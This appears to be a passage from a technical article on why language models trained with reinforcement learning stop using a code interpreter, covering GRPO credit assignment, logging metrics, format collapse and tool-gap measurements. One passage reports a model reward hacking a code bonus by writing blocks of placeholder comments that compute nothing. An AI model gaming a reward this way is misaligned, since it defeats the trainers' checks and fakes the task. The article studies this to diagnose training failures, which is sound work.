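# Why Models in Training Stop Using a Code Interpreter After Execution Errors, and How to Prevent It

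## How a model learns to reason with a code interpreter

A code interpreter is a program that runs the Python a language model writes and returns the output or an error message. Language models make mistakes in long calculations and in searches over many cases, where a few lines of code would give an exact result, so developers train them to mix reasoning in text with requests to run code. Researchers call this tool-integrated reasoning, and each request to run code is a tool call. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems, a program scores its answers, and the training process uses the scores to update the model.

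Sometimes the practice has the opposite effect. Early in training, much of the code fails, for reasons as small as a missing import. The share of answers that use the interpreter then falls, in the worst cases until the model works in text alone. This is called tool abandonment. Most of the evidence comes from 2025 and 2026 studies of open models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters, and larger systems may behave differently. Understanding how tool abandonment can happen requires knowing how the model and the interpreter work together and how a score changes the model.

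### One attempt from start to finish

An attempt, also called a trajectory or rollout, is everything the model writes and receives while it works on one problem, up to its final answer. It starts from a prompt that states the problem and explains how to mark code and the answer. The model then writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The model puts its code between two tags. When the closing tag appears, the software pauses the model and sends the code to a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. The software then adds the sandbox's output to the text between two other tags, and the model continues with either more code or its answer. *AgentMath* (2025) calls this the "generate-pause-execute-resume" loop and caps the number of tool calls per problem.

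*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the model takes the problem *q* and the text so far, *h*, and writes code *c*. The interpreter runs *c* and returns a result *r*, which the model receives only as text. Both *c* and *r* are then added to *h*, and the loop repeats.

Some systems pause to run the model's code only when a special marker follows it, so the code never runs if the model omits the marker. Bai and colleagues instead trigger execution as soon as the model completes a well-formed code block.

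*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research report on a 14-billion-parameter model, gives a short successful example. Let *p* be the least prime for which some positive integer *n* makes *n*⁴ + 1 divisible by *p*². The problem asks for the smallest such *n*. The model reasons briefly and writes code to search for *p* and *n*, and the interpreter returns (17, 110). The model then writes more code to check that 110⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17², gets back "True", and answers 110.

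Two transcripts from Feng and colleagues illustrate how code can help. The model was asked for the greatest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. Working in text, it did a lot of modular arithmetic and answered 5624, which has the property but isn't the greatest such number. With code, it looped over the digits from highest to lowest and found the correct answer, 5694. This is only one example, and the interpreter isn't the only difference, since the text answer came from before reinforcement learning and the code answer from after it.

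### What the interpreter can return

Shang and colleagues list four responses to a piece of code:

- **Printed output.** The code ran and printed something, which the model can now read.
- **Success with no printed output.** The code ran but printed nothing. Their system then returns whatever IPython, an interactive Python shell, would display.
- **An error.** The code crashed, and the model receives the error message with a traceback, the trail of lines that led to the crash.
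- **A timeout.** The code is valid Python but doesn't finish within the time limit, often because of an infinite loop or a search that is too large.

A request can also fail before any code runs. If the model formats the call incorrectly, the software cannot extract any code, so it puts a message about the format where the output would have gone.

"Success" here means only that the code ran. The code may still compute the wrong thing without any warning to the model. Bai and colleagues found that code that runs but contains a logical flaw can hurt the final answer, while code that crashes sometimes helps because the crash makes the model recheck its work.

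### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

In supervised training, developers collect finished examples and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each token of each example more likely. For tool use, the examples are whole attempts that include code and interpreter output. From them the model learns the format, roughly when to call the interpreter, and how to read a result. Many developers begin with this stage, which they call a cold start. Because the model only imitates the examples, it gets no practice with the mistakes it makes itself.

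Reinforcement learning provides that practice. The model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and the update makes the tokens in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes supervised training and reinforcement learning with one formula, in which both adjust the probability of tokens with some weight. In supervised training the weight is always 1, whereas in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative. Supervised training therefore never pushes down the probability of anything in its examples, including tool calls, while reinforcement learning can do so for a tool call the model has just made. Reinforcement learning also raised the score of Feng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 40.9% after its supervised stage to 67.0% after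 400 further steps.

### Outcome reward and the comparison within a group

The usual score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Shang and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one; Feng and colleagues and Bai and colleagues give 1 and −1. A program extracts the answer from a marked box and compares it with the known solution. Automatic checkers often fail to recognise that two algebraic expressions are equivalent, so Shang and colleagues trained only on problems whose answers are whole numbers.

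Such a reward is not based on the code itself. Developers choose it to avoid reward hacking, where a model learns to collect points without getting better at the task. But a messy attempt that happens to reach the right answer earns the same reward as a clean one.

A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the problem was. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, handles this by sampling several attempts at the same problem and comparing them with each other. Each attempt gets an advantage:

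advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are correct, and correct attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 would give the same advantages, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

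With rewards of this kind, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes, the advantage depends only on the fraction of the group that is correct:

| Correct attempts out of eight | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

On a hard problem, training strongly reinforces the rare correct attempt, whatever steps it took. If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely available training library, lists the share of such groups among the figures the library logs. The library also lets users skip dividing by the standard deviation, a step that may favour problems of certain difficulties. Without that step, the advantages in the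 worked example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

### Why every token shares one advantage

The formula gives one number per attempt, but the update works on individual tokens, and an attempt may contain thousands. Standard GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same number. Suppose that in the group above, the model makes a sound tool call and reads the output correctly, but then makes a mistake in the last line of algebra. The tokens for the reasoning, the tool call and the mistake all get −0.58. In a correct attempt, the tokens of a tool call that crashed get +1.73, like all the others.

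This is crude because the outcome reward arrives only once, at the end, with no information about which step earned it. PPO, the older method from which GRPO derives, assigns credit more finely by training a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going at each token. That model is typically about as large as the one in training, and *DeepSeekMath* points out that it is hard to make it accurate at every token when only the last one has a score. Another option is to score each reasoning step with a separate judge. In *DeepSeekMath*, this gave better results than outcome reward alone on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Shang and colleagues still decided against step scores because they need careful tuning and give the model new ways to hack the reward.

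Averaging over many groups makes the crude version workable. Training will sometimes penalize a good habit because it appeared in a wrong attempt, but the habit should still become more common if it appears more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones. Averaging can also make tool calls less common, when wrong attempts contain more of them than correct ones.

### Why training skips the interpreter's output

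In each attempt, the model writes the reasoning and the code, and the interpreter produces the results. Trainers normally mask the results so that they don't contribute to the loss, the quantity that the update tries to reduce. *SQL-ASTRA* (2026), which trains models to query databases, multiplies the loss by 1 for each reasoning token and by 0 for each execution token. In an example from Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), the model calls a calculator to compute 2+2, the calculator returns 4, and the model answers 4. The loss includes the model's request and answer but not the 4 that the calculator returned.

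Without the mask, the model would learn to predict what interpreters print. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks tool outputs because the model could otherwise come to imitate them instead of learning to call tools well. Bai and colleagues add that the returned text differs from the model's own writing and that training on it makes learning less stable.

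The mask has to line up with the right tokens, and misalignment is a common source of silent bugs. Software often converts the model's tokens to text to find the tool call, then converts the whole conversation back into tokens for the update. The second conversion can split the same text differently, and the update then applies to tokens the model never wrote. Hugging Face recommends keeping the original tokens in one running list and never recreating them from text. This mismatch can cause odd jumps in a tool-using model's loss, so it is probably worth ruling out first.

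The model still reads the masked text, but an error message has no advantage of its own. Unless the trainer adds a penalty for failed calls, an error affects training only through what the model writes next and the final reward. In one transcript from Shang and colleagues, a call crashed inside a symbolic-algebra library. The model identified the cause, ran simpler code and reached the correct answer, 117. In a GRPO group that also contained wrong attempts, training would have made both the crashed call and the repair more likely. Shang and colleagues regard this as a defect of outcome reward. When they trained with plain GRPO, the share of calls in correct attempts that produced errors fell at first, then levelled off at around 15% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

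Errors do use up tokens and turns, though. In the first stage of that project, an attempt could run to about 8,000 tokens and ten turns, and it counted as wrong if it hit the length limit without an answer. A few failed calls can therefore make an attempt fail even when the underlying idea was sound.

### Two time scales

A model can stop using the interpreter in two ways. Within one attempt, it may hit an error and finish the problem in text. This doesn't change its weights, so it is just as likely to write code at the start of the next attempt. Over many training steps, repeated weight updates can also make the model less likely to call the interpreter.

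The model changes slowly, through many small updates. Each of the 510 steps in Shang and colleagues' main run used 512 problems with 16 attempts apiece, or 8,192 attempts. GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how far one step can move the model. A single switch from code to text therefore has little effect. But if attempts that switch to text keep scoring above the rest of their groups, the model learns to switch habitually, and eventually it may not open with code at all.

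The two needn't change together. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports that, within an attempt, models were more likely to call the tool on the next turn after a failed call than after a successful one. Yet when the same researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the share of its calls that ran successfully fell during training, while its rate of tool use stayed broadly stable. Feng and colleagues saw a healthier mismatch. Their model's visible self-corrections after failed code peaked early and then became rarer, which they attributed to the model writing more code that worked the first time. Over the same run, the share of its answers that contained code rose to nearly 98%.

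## How to tell that a model is abandoning the interpreter

The clearest account of tool abandonment comes from a pilot experiment in *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu. The researchers wanted a model that answers questions about images by writing Python, for example to crop a region or calculate with the numbers in a chart. They tried training Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads images and text, using reinforcement learning without a cold start. An earlier system, DeepEyes, had learned to crop images this way.

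Early in training, the model occasionally wrote Python, but the code was often buggy or failed to run. It gradually stopped writing code and ended up giving a short chain of reasoning followed by a direct answer.

The researchers then added a bonus for writing code, borrowed from DeepEyes. At first the model wrote correct, runnable code, but with more training it settled on exactly one code block per question, typically containing placeholder comments instead of a computation. This is reward hacking, because the model earned the bonus for including code whether or not the code did anything.

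The run without the bonus fits the idea that errors drive a model away from the interpreter, but doesn't prove it. Hong and colleagues report that bad code came before abandonment, but they had no comparison run that differed only in having working code from the start. The closest is the run with the bonus, where the early code worked and the model still drifted to code that computed nothing, so removing errors may not be enough.

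In the bonus run, tracking only whether attempts contained code would have been misleading, because the figure would have been near 100%. The share of successful calls can also look perfect, because Python runs a block of comments without raising an error.

### A run in which tool use grew

Eight months earlier, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) had also skipped the cold start in *TORL* and got the opposite result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 28,740 competition problems. Over the first 100 steps, the share of answers that contained code rose from 40% to 80%. The share of code that ran without errors also rose, and it was higher in correct answers than in wrong ones. The larger model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 percentage points more than it reached with the same training but no interpreter.

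The most important difference is probably the starting model. Li and colleagues' model already wrote code in 40% of its answers with only a prompt asking it to combine reasoning with programs, while Qwen2.5-VL did so only occasionally. *ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast between two models trained with identical settings to crop videos. Qwen3-VL-8B, which started with stronger tool-use habits, at least tried the tool, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B never called it during reinforcement learning. The paper cautions that the two models also differ in other ways.

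The tasks also differed. A short loop over cases can solve many competition problems, whereas a model can often answer a question about an image from the image alone. Failures also had few consequences in the mathematics runs. The model saw only the last line of each error message and could run code only once per attempt, and the main runs had no penalty for code that crashed. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so the explanation based on the starting model remains a good guess.

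The Shanghai curves also cannot show a decline from many calls to one, because the model could run code only once. Li and colleagues did find that a growing share of the code came before the final answer, which suggests that the model increasingly used code to find answers and not only to check them.

### What to log

A trainer can compute the following from the stored attempts at each step:

- Code ratio: the share of attempts that contain at least one tool call.
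- Calls per tool-using attempt: the mean number of calls, leaving out attempts with none.
- Execution success rate: the share of tool calls that run without an error.
- Another call after an error: the share of failed calls that the model follows with a further call in the same attempt.
- Another call after a success: the same share for calls that ran.
- Accuracy with and without calls: the share of correct answers among attempts that used the tool and among those that didn't.
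- Malformed requests: the share of attempts with code, or fragments of a tool call, that the software never ran.

It is tempting to log one average, the number of calls over all attempts. That average is the code ratio multiplied by the calls per tool-using attempt, and the two factors can move in different directions. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, show how far apart they can get. They taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use Python and an image-zoom tool from three sets of examples, whose tool-using attempts contained one call, two or three calls, or at least four. Each version then went through the same 32 steps of reinforcement learning and answered 6,431 test questions, once with the tools and once without them:

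| Calls in the tool-using examples | Share of attempts that used a tool | Calls per tool-using attempt | Accuracy with tools available | Accuracy with tools removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75.0% | 1.32 | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 20.8% | 3.03 | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 5.4% | 6.32 | 66.2% | 68.9% |

With tools available, the three models score within 1.5 points of each other, so you couldn't tell from accuracy alone that one of them had nearly stopped using tools. That model called a tool in about one attempt in twenty but made more than six calls when it did, for an average of 0.34 calls per attempt (0.054 × 6.32). A model that makes a single call in a third of its attempts has nearly the same average but a quite different problem. Long examples don't always lead models to stop using tools. Hu and colleagues note that another project, ASTER, found them helpful.

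Execution success is easy to misread because it covers only the calls the model still makes. *RTPO* (2026) reports a run in which tool calls fell from 7.34 to 0.94 per "trunk" (the paper's unit of sampling) between steps 10 and 50, while execution success rose from 74% to 93%. The success rate alone can't show whether the model got better at writing code or stopped attempting the code most likely to fail. Separate counts of timeouts and of calls that ran but printed nothing are also useful. The second count would have exposed the placeholder comments in the Xiaohongshu run.

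A low rate of follow-up calls after errors means little unless it is compared with the rate after successes, when the model may not call again because it already has its answer. If only the rate after errors falls during training, the model is increasingly giving up when code fails. If both rates fall together, the model is using the interpreter less persistently in general, and errors are a less likely cause.

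These figures also have to agree with each other, which gives a check on the logging code. Every tool-using attempt has exactly one last call. With *k* calls per tool-using attempt, a share 1/*k* of all calls are last calls, and the model follows the remaining calls with another. If *s* is the execution success rate, *a* the rate of another call after an error, and *b* the rate after a success, then

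1 − 1/*k* = (1 − *s*)*a* + *sb*

Suppose 60% of calls succeed, and the model calls again after 65% of errors and 40% of successes. The right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.50, so *k* must be 2. If the logged value of *k* is different, the software is probably dropping or double-counting calls.

Accuracy with and without calls is the hardest of these measurements to interpret. If the model calls the tool mainly on hard problems, attempts that use it will look worse even when it helps. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes most of this bias, and GRPO already samples several attempts per problem. Another option is to rerun the whole test without tools, as Hu and colleagues did. This also compares the same questions, but it measures the value of having tools available rather than the value of any particular call.

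Finally, a low but steady rate of tool use doesn't mean that a model is abandoning the tool. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes GRPO runs in which about 20–35% of attempts used a tool throughout training.

A fall in the average number of calls can also be harmless. After the failed pilot, Hong and colleagues added a cold start and trained again. The average declined steadily, but the number of calls still varied widely between attempts, and the model still made many calls on difficult questions. They interpreted this as the model learning when it needs the tool. The standard deviation of the number of calls is therefore worth logging too, because it shrinks towards zero when every attempt converges on no calls or on exactly one.

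### Five problems that look alike

Several faults can make tool use or reward fall, and their remedies differ. The table shows the typical pattern for each fault.

| Problem | Code ratio | Calls per tool-using attempt | Execution success rate | What the attempts look like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool abandonment | Falls towards zero | May stay high | Often rises, as few calls remain | Text answers with no code in them |
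| Interaction collapse | Stays high | Falls to one or a few | Steady or rising | Code appears after the answer and only checks it |
| Falling execution success | Roughly stable | Stable or rising | Falls | Well-formed calls whose code crashes more often |
| Broken call format | Falls, sometimes suddenly | Unreliable | Unreliable, as many requests never run | Wrong or unclosed tags, or code left in the prose |
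| Endless retries | Stays high | Rises towards the limit | Usually low | The same call again and again until the budget runs out |

The numeric columns narrow down the possibilities, but the last column usually distinguishes between those that remain, so it is worth reading a few dozen attempts. In the Xiaohongshu run with the bonus, for example, the model wrote one code block per question, which would look like interaction collapse in the numeric columns, but the attempts contained no checks.

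Execution success fell in the 3-billion-parameter run from *When Credit Turns Against Tools*. The same researchers also used Feng and colleagues' ReTool method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which increasingly answered without tools. Feng and colleagues had seen the opposite in their own 32-billion-parameter model, so a method that sustains tool use in one model may not do so in another.

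### When the call format breaks

A model that garbles its tags will appear to have stopped using the tool, even if it still produces sensible code.

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the most dramatic version in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on tasks that require a series of calls to ready-made functions rather than Python the model writes itself. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed abruptly. Its reward dropped to near zero, and its output probabilities moved far from the original model's.

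To find out what had happened, they sorted the outputs from each stage of training into four groups:

- Healthy tool calls, with matching tags and valid content.
- Healthy responses in ordinary text, with no stray tags.
- Polluted outputs, which mix text with misplaced or incomplete tags.
- Collapsed outputs, which contain almost nothing but control tokens, the special tokens that mark where a call or a turn begins and ends.

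Early in training, nearly all outputs were normal. Then fragments of tool-call tags appeared inside ordinary sentences. Eventually, the typical output was a tag that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the end-of-turn marker. Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to sudden rises in the probability of these control tokens, which training had reinforced far too strongly.

The collapsed model was also tested on ACEBench, a separate function-calling benchmark, to see whether it had lost the underlying skill. It scored 0% when it had to use the call format from its training, but 24.75% with the benchmark's own format, close to the untrained model's 26%. So the collapse was mostly tied to one format. However, the remaining skill was fairly basic, as both models scored zero on tasks that take several turns, even in the benchmark's own format.

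This suggests an easy test for any model that suddenly stops making valid calls is to request the same calls in a different format. If the model then makes valid calls, the format is the problem. The test doesn't explain why the control tokens became so likely.

Ordinary evaluation can also miss formatting failures. Evaluations often take the most likely next token at every step, and when Yang and colleagues did this, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote well-formed calls. Reinforcement learning samples tokens more randomly to get varied attempts, and with this sampling the model often used the wrong tag for a tool call, left tags unclosed and omitted the marked answer. Its format score fell from about 1 to about 0.1. Trainers should therefore measure how often calls are malformed in the attempts they train on. Yang and colleagues also tried teaching the model the other tag in supervised training, but during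 reinforcement learning it then wrote the original tag more often than the one it had learned.

The same model also mostly stopped calling the interpreter. Its calls per attempt fell from 2.50 after the cold start to 0.02 under plain GRPO. The drop to near zero took only seven steps. Its average format score was 0.13 both before and after, so worsening format probably doesn't explain the fall. A run can have both problems at once, and repairing the tags will then restore only some of the calls.

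*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei report on training coding agents, describes a collapse in a larger model. Qwen3-30B-A3B worked on software repositories by running shell commands and editing files. Over 29 steps, its average number of turns per attempt fell from 18.9 to 0.96, and its training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050. In a typical late attempt, the model wrote a single turn with no tool call. It still wrote shell commands, but as code blocks in ordinary prose, so they didn't run.

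The reward and the commands in the prose both suggest a broken format, though the call counts alone look like tool abandonment. A model that abandons the interpreter on mathematics problems can still score well in text, but a coding agent that never edits a file cannot fix anything. Failed sandboxes don't explain the collapse, since set-up failures never exceeded 1.6% of attempts from step 17 on.

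The training software recomputes the probability of each token the model wrote, and the result should match the probability when the model wrote it. In Du and colleagues' run, agreement between the two fell from 0.995 to 0.851 at step 22. They couldn't tell whether the mismatch contributed to the collapse or resulted from it. Either way, agreement is useful to monitor as a warning, because it dropped below 0.95 eight steps before they stopped the run.

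### When the model keeps calling

Endless retries are the opposite of abandonment, but they can lower the reward in much the same way. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that about 70% of the dialogues in one plain GRPO setting contained an exactly repeated tool call. The model saw no text indicating that its call had failed, so it repeated the call. A code interpreter normally returns an error message, which makes this cause less likely, but a system that hides errors or returns an empty result could produce the same loop.

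Retries can also increase while accuracy is rising. In a successful run on a 35-billion-parameter model, Du and colleagues saw the share of solved validation tasks rise from 63.8% to 68.6%, while the share of attempts that used up their budget in a repeated pattern rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. Counting exact repeats is an easy way to detect a growing retry problem.

### Reading an invented log

Suppose a trainer logs these figures from a mathematics run. The numbers are invented, but they obey the equation above, apart from rounding.

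| Measurement | Step 0 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code ratio | 64% | 57% | 30% | 8% |
| Calls per tool-using attempt | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Execution success rate | 60% | 62% | 70% | 82% |
| Another call after an error | 65% | 61% | 45% | 27% |
| Another call after a success | 40% | 39% | 41% | 40% |
| Attempts with malformed requests | 3% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
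| Attempts with an exactly repeated call | 5% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Accuracy of attempts with calls | 28% | 31% | 38% | 46% |
| Accuracy of attempts without calls | 33% | 36% | 38% | 39% |
| Overall accuracy | 30% | 33% | 38% | 40% |

The average number of calls over all attempts has fallen tenfold, from 1.28 to 0.13, even though two of the most commonly watched figures have improved. Overall accuracy is up by ten points, and far more of the code runs. Most of the drop in calls comes from the code ratio, which fell by a factor of eight, while calls per tool-using attempt fell by a factor of only 1.25. This matches tool abandonment rather than interaction collapse, in which the model would still call the tool in most attempts.

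The other rows of the diagnostic table don't fit, because execution success is rising, malformed requests are rare, and exact repeats have nearly vanished. The trainer should still search the text-only answers for Python that never ran, in case the counter for malformed requests misses some. If 60% of those answers at step 150 contained such code, the diagnosis would change to a broken format.

After a success, the model is as likely to call the interpreter again as it was at the start, but after an error the rate has dropped from 65% to 27%. Errors are therefore a sensible place to look first for the cause, though this evidence is only suggestive because the mix of problems on which the model still uses the tool has probably changed too.

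That change in the mix also affects the accuracy figures. At step 150, attempts that call the interpreter are seven points more accurate than attempts that don't, but the model may be reserving it for problems where code is easy to write. To learn whether the calls the model stopped making would have helped, the trainer would have to compare attempts at the same problems or repeat the test with the interpreter removed.

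The trainer could have seen the problem at step 100, because the code ratio had halved in 50 steps. At that point, 30% of attempts still used the tool, which left plenty of calls for training to reinforce.

### Whether the tool use comes back, and what happens in larger models

Tool use can recover even after its measured rate falls to zero. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to crop images with code. After each call, one copy received the cropped image and the other received a fixed text notice that the output had been skipped. The two copies were otherwise trained the same way.

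The copy that received images had stopped calling the tool by step 300. At step 800, its tool-use rate was still 0% on all six test sets, although it answered about 75% of the questions in one set correctly. The copy that received only text also measured 0%, at step 200, but it was calling the tool again by step 400 and used it on 75% of questions at step 800.

One zero on a test set is therefore not conclusive, because training attempts are more random than test answers and some may still contain calls that the updates can reinforce. Several zeros in a row, in both training attempts and tests, are much more serious, because GRPO can't reward a call that the model never makes. Du and colleagues treat an average close to one turn per attempt as the end of a run, which is reasonable for a coding agent because it can do nothing without its tools.

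Most of these cases involve models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but *CARE-PO* (2026) reports one at 27 billion. It compares its own method with OTC-PO, an earlier method that rewards models for making fewer tool calls. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with OTC-PO made no calls, and its success rate in training had also fallen. The model trained with the paper's own method levelled off at about three calls per attempt and made none in fewer than 1% of attempts. A model of this size can therefore abandon its tools, but because OTC-PO's reward discouraged calls from the start, this case provides little evidence about whether execution errors are a cause.

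No known laboratory report from 2026 describes a model larger than about 30 billion parameters abandoning a code interpreter because of execution errors. Larger models probably write fewer broken calls, which would make the problem rarer. But laboratories have little reason to publish their failed runs, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that large models don't have it.

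## When giving up the interpreter is a loss and when it is not

A trainer can't tell from a falling code ratio whether anything has gone wrong. The model may have learned to be more efficient. Every call uses tokens and time and may crash, so skipping the interpreter makes sense when the model can solve a problem in text, and some developers use rewards that discourage needless calls. Or the model may have stopped writing code before it could learn to write it well, because its early code often failed and text answers scored better. Both can happen in the same run, on different problems.

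### Three scores on the same problems

Telling them apart takes three scores on the same problems:

- The trained model with the interpreter available.
- The same model with the interpreter removed.
- A model trained from the same start to keep using the interpreter, with the interpreter available.

The tool gap is the trained model's score with the interpreter minus its score without it, and it measures what the interpreter contributes now. The forgone gain is the tool-keeping model's score minus the trained model's score, both with the interpreter, and it estimates what the trained model gave up. Measuring the forgone gain requires a second training run, but the tool gap is not an adequate substitute, because a model that has stopped calling the interpreter will usually have a small tool gap, however much the interpreter could have helped it.

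*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports all three figures on BeyondAIME, a set of very hard competition problems. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, solved 66.0% without Python and only 58.0% with Python available, although it made almost no calls. After the researchers trained the same model to use Python, it solved 82.5%, so the forgone gain was 24.5 points, even though the tool gap of −8 points alone would have favored taking Python away. The original model hadn't abandoned Python during this training, so the case shows how much accuracy a model can lose by not using Python, but not how a model comes to stop using it.

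Python doesn't account for all 24.5 points. The newly trained model also solved 71.0% with Python removed, five points more than the original, so only 11.5 points of its score depended on having Python. Testing the tool-keeping model without tools is therefore worthwhile too, though that score can also mislead. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on examples that used code, its text-only accuracy fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, because it kept writing programs in text and making up their output. Comparing against that score would exaggerate the interpreter's value.

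### A model that improved while it stopped using its tool

Some of the best evidence for the efficiency view comes from a model that zooms in on parts of an image. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to zoom, on 1,200 questions about how objects in photographs are arranged in three dimensions. Its accuracy on 3DSRBench, a test with 5,250 multiple-choice questions of this kind, rose from 54.5% to 59.2%. Meanwhile, the share of attempts in which it zoomed fell from about 20% to near 2% within 80 training steps.

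Kim and colleagues suggest that training favoured direct answers because they are shorter and vary less. To zoom, the model has to pick a region, take in a second image and combine it with the first. Some simpler explanations don't fit well. The researchers used a version of the loss that reduces GRPO's preference for short answers, and they excluded attempts that ran out of turns from the comparison instead of counting them as failures. Tool use also fell from about 40% to near zero on a larger set of 6,000 questions. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish the cause.

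They then trained four more versions to find out whether the tool had mattered:

| Training | Accuracy on 3DSRBench | Attempts that zoomed at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.2% | about 2% |
| Zooming banned throughout | 58.1% | 0% |
| Bonus for correct attempts that zoom | 59.9% | 100% |
| Extra pressure towards varied attempts | 62.9% | about 3% |
| The same pressure, with zooming banned | 57.8% | 0% |

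The version with the bonus used the zoom tool in every attempt but scored only 0.7 points higher than the ordinary run, so the ordinary run lost very little by not zooming.

The most successful version had an entropy term in its training objective, which pushes the model towards less predictable tokens when its output becomes too uniform. Its crops overlapped less than those of the ordinary run, so it looked at more of the image. It also ended up rarely zooming, but the entropy term gave no improvement when the researchers banned zooming from the start. The model still scored 62.5% when they used the term for only the first 60 steps. Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool served as scaffolding, because early zooming exposed the model to evidence that helped it learn to answer without zooming. On a medical image test with several other tools, the entropy version again did best (48.8%),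 ahead of the bonus (47.2%) and ordinary training (46.3%).

I would not rely much on the differences of about one point, because each method has a single reported accuracy and another run might reverse them. The five-point difference between the entropy versions with and without zooming is harder to dismiss, although both figures are the best accuracy reached during training. If that difference is real, the efficiency view is only partly right, because the model could do without the tool at the end of training but not from the beginning.

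Frequent tool use doesn't prove that the tool helps, either. The copy of the model that Shao and colleagues trained on text notices instead of cropped images still called the tool often. Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Tool-to-Self* that such training can match training with real crops, in which case the returned image adds little.

### What the tool fixes and what it breaks

A small tool gap can also hide large effects that cancel out. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated them for two models trained to crop and zoom, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They tested saved versions of each model on six image benchmarks, with and without the tool, and split the gap into four parts:

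tool gap = failures fixed with a call + failures fixed without a call − successes broken with a call − successes broken without a call

"Failures" and "successes" refer to the model's answers without the tool, and each part is a share of all questions. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. When the tool is available, the model fixes eight failures with calls and two without, but breaks three successes with calls and four without, so its accuracy rises only to 63%. Answers can change without a call because the prompt now includes a description of the tool, which may also be why Cheng and colleagues' model did worse when Python was available.

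Both models improved with and without the tool. Ma and colleagues attribute only 30% of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL to changes in the tool gap, and the rest to improvement in the model itself. Training mostly reduced the harm from the tool and did little to help the models use it on questions they still couldn't answer alone.

Ma and colleagues also trained both models without the tool. When tested without it, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. These results don't support the scaffolding idea, but the benchmarks mainly require finding small details, while Kim and colleagues' questions require spatial reasoning.

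The remaining failures suggest that the model could have used the tool more, even though these averages make it look dispensable. On three of the benchmarks, Ma and colleagues collected questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training. With the tool available, the trained model still failed 370 of them, making no call on 271 and a call that didn't help on the other 99.

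Two of the researchers examined 100 of the 271 failures without a call and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. If the rest are similar, the model missed a needed call in about 222 of the 370 failures, or 60%. More calls wouldn't necessarily have fixed them, though. Among the 99 failures with a call, the model cropped the wrong region in 52 and chose the right region but still answered wrongly in 37. In the other ten, the target was still hard to make out after zooming. When the researchers added a small bonus for correct answers that used the tool, Qwen2.5-VL's calls fixed more failures but also turned more successes into failures.

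*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports a similar pattern for other tools, including a calculator. Calls tend to help on problems the model does poorly on alone and can hurt on those it already does well on. A test of mostly problems the model can already solve may therefore show no loss from giving up the tool, even if the model badly needs it for the rest.

### What a model can learn to do for itself

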